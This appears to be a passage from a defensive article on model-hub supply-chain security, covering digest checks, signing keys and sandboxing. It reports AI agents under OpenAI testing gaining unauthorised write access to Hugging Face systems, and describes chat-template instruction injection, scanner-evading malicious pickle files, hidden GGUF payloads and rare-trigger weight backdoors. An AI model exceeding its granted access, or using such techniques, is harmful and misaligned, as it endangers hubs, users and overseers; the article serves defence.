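Recovery needs a second channel, because the intruder could have signed a replacement key in DigiNotar's name as easily as DigiNotar could. Browser makers provided that channel through software updates signed with their own keys. The root keys in The Update Framework serve the same purpose, unless the attacker has also stolen enough of them to meet the signing threshold.

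A publisher should announce this second channel before anything goes wrong, for example by printing a recovery key's digest in the model's paper, because after a theft users may receive contradictory announcements from the publisher and the thief. Preparing takes little effort, but the recovery key needs separate storage and separate keyholders. If it is on the same server as the everyday key, one intruder can take both.

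### The hub was breached

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing gained unauthorised access to part of Hugging Face's internal systems. According to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), the attack ended on 13 July and Hugging Face first disclosed it publicly on 16 July. Users who downloaded models between those dates had no reason to be suspicious.

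Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, its hosted demonstration programs, and reported that it had verified its container images and published software packages as clean. A more detailed report followed on 27 July. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* summarises that report and notes that the agents had obtained write permissions. But Hugging Face found no unauthorised commit, workflow change, container image or package that had shipped, and no database writes from the machines it examined.

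These findings come from the company whose systems the agents entered, and they depend on which logs survived and which machines investigators examined. An outsider can't confirm them from the hub's own records, though nothing suggests that the findings are wrong.

Digests that other people recorded before the breach provide a separate test. A user who made a manifest of a model in June can download the model again and compare digests. The user has to compute the new digests from the download, not copy them from the hub's page. If they all match the manifest, the hub is now serving that user the same bytes as in June. Someone who kept the old files but no manifest can hash those files to get the earlier digests, provided nobody has altered them on disk.

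This test can't cover a model that first appeared during the breach, so its publisher has to compare the hosted copy with the original. Other people's downloads also wouldn't reveal a file that an intruder sent to only one customer. To detect that, the customer would need to have kept the file or its digest.

An outside organisation could prepare such a test for the whole hub. Every day it would save Hugging Face's published list of file names and SHA-256 digests, then put the digest of that list in a public log. It wouldn't need to store any weights. After a breach, it would download files and compare their digests with the last list saved before the intrusion.

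Checking every file would be slow but possible. According to Faisal, the GGUF repositories in Düzgün's scan hold 2.56 petabytes. One processor core hashing 1.5 GB per second would take about 20 days to process them, and downloading them over a 10-gigabit connection would take about 24 days. Checking a random sample would be much faster. If an intruder had altered one file in a thousand, checking 3,000 files would have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered file. The sample would probably miss an attack on a single popular model, so the organisation should check the most-downloaded models first.

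An independently published digest helps only if someone checks the download against it. In early 2021 an intruder altered a script that many companies' build systems downloaded from Codecov, a maker of software-testing tools. Codecov had published the correct digest on GitHub, but about two months passed before a customer compared it with the downloaded script's digest and reported the mismatch.

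### What the defences cost

| Defence | What it can catch | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several sources for a digest | A false first pin, a breached hub | A malicious publisher | Time for each new pin, more false alarms |
| Public log | Secret use of a stolen signing account | Entries that nobody examines | Continuous monitoring, loss of privacy |
| Threshold approval | One stolen account, one careless agent | An error that all approvers share | Slower releases, risk of lockout |
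| Delay | Attacks that others discover quickly | Dormant or unnoticed attacks | Later fixes and features |
| Inspection | Malicious code, templates and hidden data | Most backdoors in weights | Staff time, false alarms |

For a small team, finding the repository through the publisher's website and waiting a week before adoption probably give the most protection for the least work. A hub or a large company can do all five.

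Several sources for a digest give much more protection when they are independent. If three independent sources each have a 1% chance of being wrong, all three will be wrong about once in a million cases. If two of them copied the digest from the hub, the team has only two independent sources, and an attacker at the hub can corrupt both copies to defeat a rule that accepts any two matching answers. Requiring all three to agree is safer, but about 3% of new pins would then need an investigation. Approvals have the same problem, because two people who both read the digest from the hub's page have relied on a single source.

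A public log works better with a delay. If clients wait a week after a signature appears in the log before trusting it, the publisher has a week to notice an entry it didn't make and warn them. Without the delay, the log may only help establish what happened. The publisher also needs someone to respond to alerts, even during holidays, which may cost more than running the monitoring program.

A delay helps only if somebody finds the attack before the delay ends. The fake Privacy Filter repository seems to have lasted less than a day after it began to attract attention, so a one-week wait would have avoided it. HiddenLayer also found six repositories with a nearly identical malicious script, and they had been online for 13 days. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two malicious pickle models that apparently went unnoticed for more than eight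 months, longer than almost any team would wait.

The wait should also restart whenever the publisher changes a file. The Mir2k models' templates became dangerous days after the first upload, so a user who waited only a short time from that date could still have downloaded the dangerous version.

Inspection is practical for the readable parts of a release. Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* points out that anyone who reads a chat template can spot added instructions, but that people don't yet treat templates as security-relevant code. In January 2026, Hugging Face hosted over 180,000 quantized models, which shared only around 2,600 distinct templates. At five minutes each, one person could read them all in about 217 hours, or less than six working weeks. The reviewer could then publish the digests of the harmless ones, and other users would need to read only templates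 whose digests weren't on the list.

Automatic scanners are faster but can miss simple tricks. Help Net Security reports that PickleScan stopped with an error on the two pickle models because their creators had deliberately broken them. Python would have run the malicious instructions before it reached the broken part. A hub should therefore treat a scanner error as a failed check. Düzgün warns that antivirus programs didn't detect the compressed program in one of the Mir2k models. Comparing the file's length with the length its header implies would have revealed the extra bytes without any knowledge of the malware.

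Düzgün's tool, gguf-radar, can also rebuild a GGUF file without the hidden data and leave the weights unchanged. The rebuilt file has a different digest, so the publisher's signature no longer matches and the user has to pin the new digest. The user then has to trust the tool as well as the publisher.

Behavioural testing is the main way to check the weights themselves, but it works poorly against a rare trigger. If one prompt in 10,000 activates a backdoor, a test with 1,000 random prompts has a 9.5% chance of activating it. Reaching 95% takes about 30,000 prompts, and the tester still has to recognise the bad behaviour. If the trigger is a string of ten random letters, there are about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ possibilities, and trying them all at a thousand per second would take roughly 4,500 years.

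Limiting what the model can reach is often easier than proving it harmless. The timdedid templates depended on an agent that could run commands, so the same model in a program that only displays text could not have run the script. An agent that needs to run commands can run them in a container without passwords, write access to the team's pins or an open connection to the internet. This makes the agent less convenient and doesn't stop it from giving bad answers, but it reduces the damage from a bad root that every other check has missed.
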